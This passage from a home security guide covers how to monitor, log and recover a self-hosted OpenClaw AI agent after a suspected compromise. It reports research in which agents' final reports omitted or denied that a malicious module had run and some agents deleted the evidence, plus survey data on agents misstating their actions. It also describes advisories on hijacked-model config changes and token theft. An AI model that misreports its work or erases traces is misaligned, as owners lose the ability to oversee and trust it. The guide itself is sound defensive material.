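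An agent can still help by running the test commands, provided the owner reads the raw output in the log and doesn't treat the agent's summary as the result.

### When to repeat the tests

The owner should save the commands and the filled-in table on the laptop and run the tests again after any of these changes:

- **A router update or reset**, which can restore default settings or turn on IPv6.
- **A new device**, because it may offer services that nobody has tested, or take an address that an exception already covers.
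- **A changed network mode**, such as a virtual machine switched from NAT to bridged, or a router switched to access-point mode.
- **A new VPN**, on the router or on the agent's machine, because it adds a route that existing rules may not cover.

Repeating the isolation tests every month or two is sensible even if nothing seems to have changed, because the provider can assign a new IPv6 block without notice.

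### Keep logs where the agent can't change them

An agent's report of its work can leave out the most important event. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder that also contained a Python file with the same name as a standard library. When a program loads that library, Python may run the local file instead. The file in this test only wrote a harmless marker, but an attacker's file could do anything the agent's user account is allowed to do.

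The file ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those, the agent's final report didn't mention the problem. Three reports denied that the file had run, including one from a trial in which it ran 19 times. In ten trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, so someone who looked only at the folder afterwards could have missed what happened. Yang and colleagues could reconstruct it because a monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded every change to the files. They tested only one agent program, with only six trials per model. Results varied by model; GPT-6 Astra, for example, never ran the file.

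Users describe similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,623 failures that people reported on Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent misstated what it had done, and in 3.2% it misstated the condition of its environment. These percentages depend on what people choose to post about, so they don't measure how often agents fail. In the paper's survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

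In the example home, three records are worth keeping outside the mini PC:

1. The router's log of blocked packets from the agent's network (rules 3, 4, 5 and 7), along with logins to its settings page.
2. The proxy's log of every request, permitted or refused.
3. The login and usage history that the email and model providers keep.

Many routers keep their log in memory and lose it when they restart. Some can send it to another device, such as the storage drive, where the mini PC can't alter it.

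### Which signs matter

| Sign | Innocent cause | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to many home addresses | The owner's own tests; a program looking for printers | The attempts run through the addresses in order, or try ports 22 and 445 |
| Repeated blocked attempts | Updates, usage statistics, a saved link to a device | The destination is new, or the attempts began after the agent read a web page or email |
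| A new listening port | An update, or a connector the owner installed | Nobody can name the program, or other devices can reach it |
| A changed schedule | A reminder the owner asked for; system maintenance | The task downloads something or sends data out |
| Changed saved instructions | The agent's ordinary notes | A new rule names a recipient, trusts a new source or tells the agent to hide something |

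Repeated blocked connection attempts are often harmless. *Secure your smart home in 2026* describes smart devices that keep trying to report their status to an Apple Home hub on another network, adding a log entry each time. The owner can also ignore the mini PC's blocked attempts to send usage statistics. A single attempt by the mini PC to connect to port 445 on the storage drive deserves more attention, because nothing on the mini PC should still be using the drive.

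Running `sudo ss -tlnp` on the mini PC shows which program is listening on a new port. Microsoft advises checking whether the program needs the port and who can reach it. If access is wider than intended, the company recommends isolating the machine and replacing the agent's logins.

Changes to schedules and instructions are easier to see with a clean copy for comparison. The owner can save the agent's workspace on the laptop as `agent-clean` straight after installation, and later run:

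```
scp -r owner@192.168.50.60:.openclaw/workspace ~/agent-today
diff -r ~/agent-clean ~/agent-today
```

The second command lists every difference, but it doesn't cover the operating system's scheduled tasks or OpenClaw's settings file, which is outside the workspace. On most Linux computers, `crontab -l` and `systemctl list-timers --all` show the scheduled tasks. The settings file also needs checking. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a flaw that let a hijacked model make lasting changes to OpenClaw's settings, including those for running commands and for the proxy. OpenClaw had protected certain settings with a list that its developers maintained by hand, and they hadn't kept it up to date as they added new settings.

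Sometimes a household should act even when it sees no sign of a compromise. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned of a flaw that could let an attacker use a single malicious link to steal the Gateway's token and take over the Gateway in milliseconds. It told users to replace their tokens and other logins if they had visited untrusted sites while running a vulnerable version.

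### Respond in order

If the owner can't explain a serious sign, it is safer to treat it as a compromise than to wait for proof.

1. **Disconnect the agent's machine.** Unplug its network cable. If it uses Wi-Fi, turn off the agent's network on the router, because a hijacked machine can switch its own Wi-Fi back on. For a virtual machine, disconnect its network card from the host. Leave the machine running for now.
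2. **Preserve the logs.** Save the router's and the proxy's logs first. Then use a keyboard and screen to copy the agent's records from the mini PC to an empty USB stick.
3. **Revoke the agent's tokens from another device.** The phone, on mobile data, is a good choice because the router may be compromised too.
4. **Check the router.** Look for changed name servers, new port forwards, remote access, unfamiliar VPN users and altered firewall rules.
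5. **Check the devices the agent could reach.** The test table and the router's exceptions show which ones to start with.
6. **Rebuild the agent's machine from a clean image.**

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends replacing logins before reviewing logs. That order is better if someone is already sending email from the owner's account, since disconnecting the mini PC doesn't stop an attacker who has copied a token. Otherwise, copying the logs first is worth the few minutes it takes, because OpenClaw keeps its daily log in `/tmp/openclaw/` by default, and many Linux systems empty `/tmp` when they restart.

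Each agent's conversations are in a `sessions` folder under `~/.openclaw/agents/`. They can show which message or page carried the attack and what the agent did next. Anyone who sends them to OpenClaw or a security company should remove passwords and private details first. OpenClaw also asks for the time of the incident, the software version and whether other devices could reach the Gateway.

For step 3, email comes first because an attacker can use it to reset other passwords. The owner should sign out all sessions, remove unfamiliar app permissions and forwarding rules, and then change the password, since changing the password alone may leave existing tokens valid. The model provider's key, the chat service's token, the hub's token and any SSH keys on the mini PC come next. The owner should also check the accounts behind any keys in the proxy. OpenClaw recommends confirming that the old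 login for its Gateway no longer works, which is good practice for every service that allows it.

An attacker who changes the router's DNS server can send every device in the home to false addresses. If the owner finds this or any other unexplained change, the router needs a factory reset, current firmware and a new password. Entering the settings by hand is safer than restoring a recent backup, which could bring back the attacker's changes.

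In the example home, the failed IPv6 test means the agent could reach the router until the owner corrected rule 3. The agent could also reach the hub through the exception for the lights, so the owner should check the hub for new users, tokens and automations. If the agent could ever write to the storage drive, the owner should pause automatic backups before they replace good copies with damaged ones, and check the drive for changed files and new accounts. A camera or television with signs of intrusion needs a factory reset, an update and a new password.

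### Rebuild from a clean image

Deleting the suspicious skill or task isn't enough, because an attacker may have left others. The two OpenClaw backups that Microsoft distinguishes need different treatment at this point:

| Backup | What it contains | After a suspected compromise |
|---|---|---|
| `.openclaw/workspace/` | The agent's working state, without its logins | Restore a copy from before the incident, after reading it |
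| `.openclaw/` | The working state, plus tokens and passwords | Don't restore it; replace every login it contains |

Even the workspace backup can contain a password that the agent wrote in its notes. If the owner can't tell when the compromise began, starting with an empty workspace is safest.

The owner uses the laptop to download the operating system and write it to a USB stick, then erases the mini PC's disk during installation. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the owner can instead restore a snapshot from before the agent first ran and install updates. The owner then installs the current version of the agent and only the skills it still needs, and repeats the isolation tests before entering the first new login, so that there is nothing on the machine to steal if a test fails.
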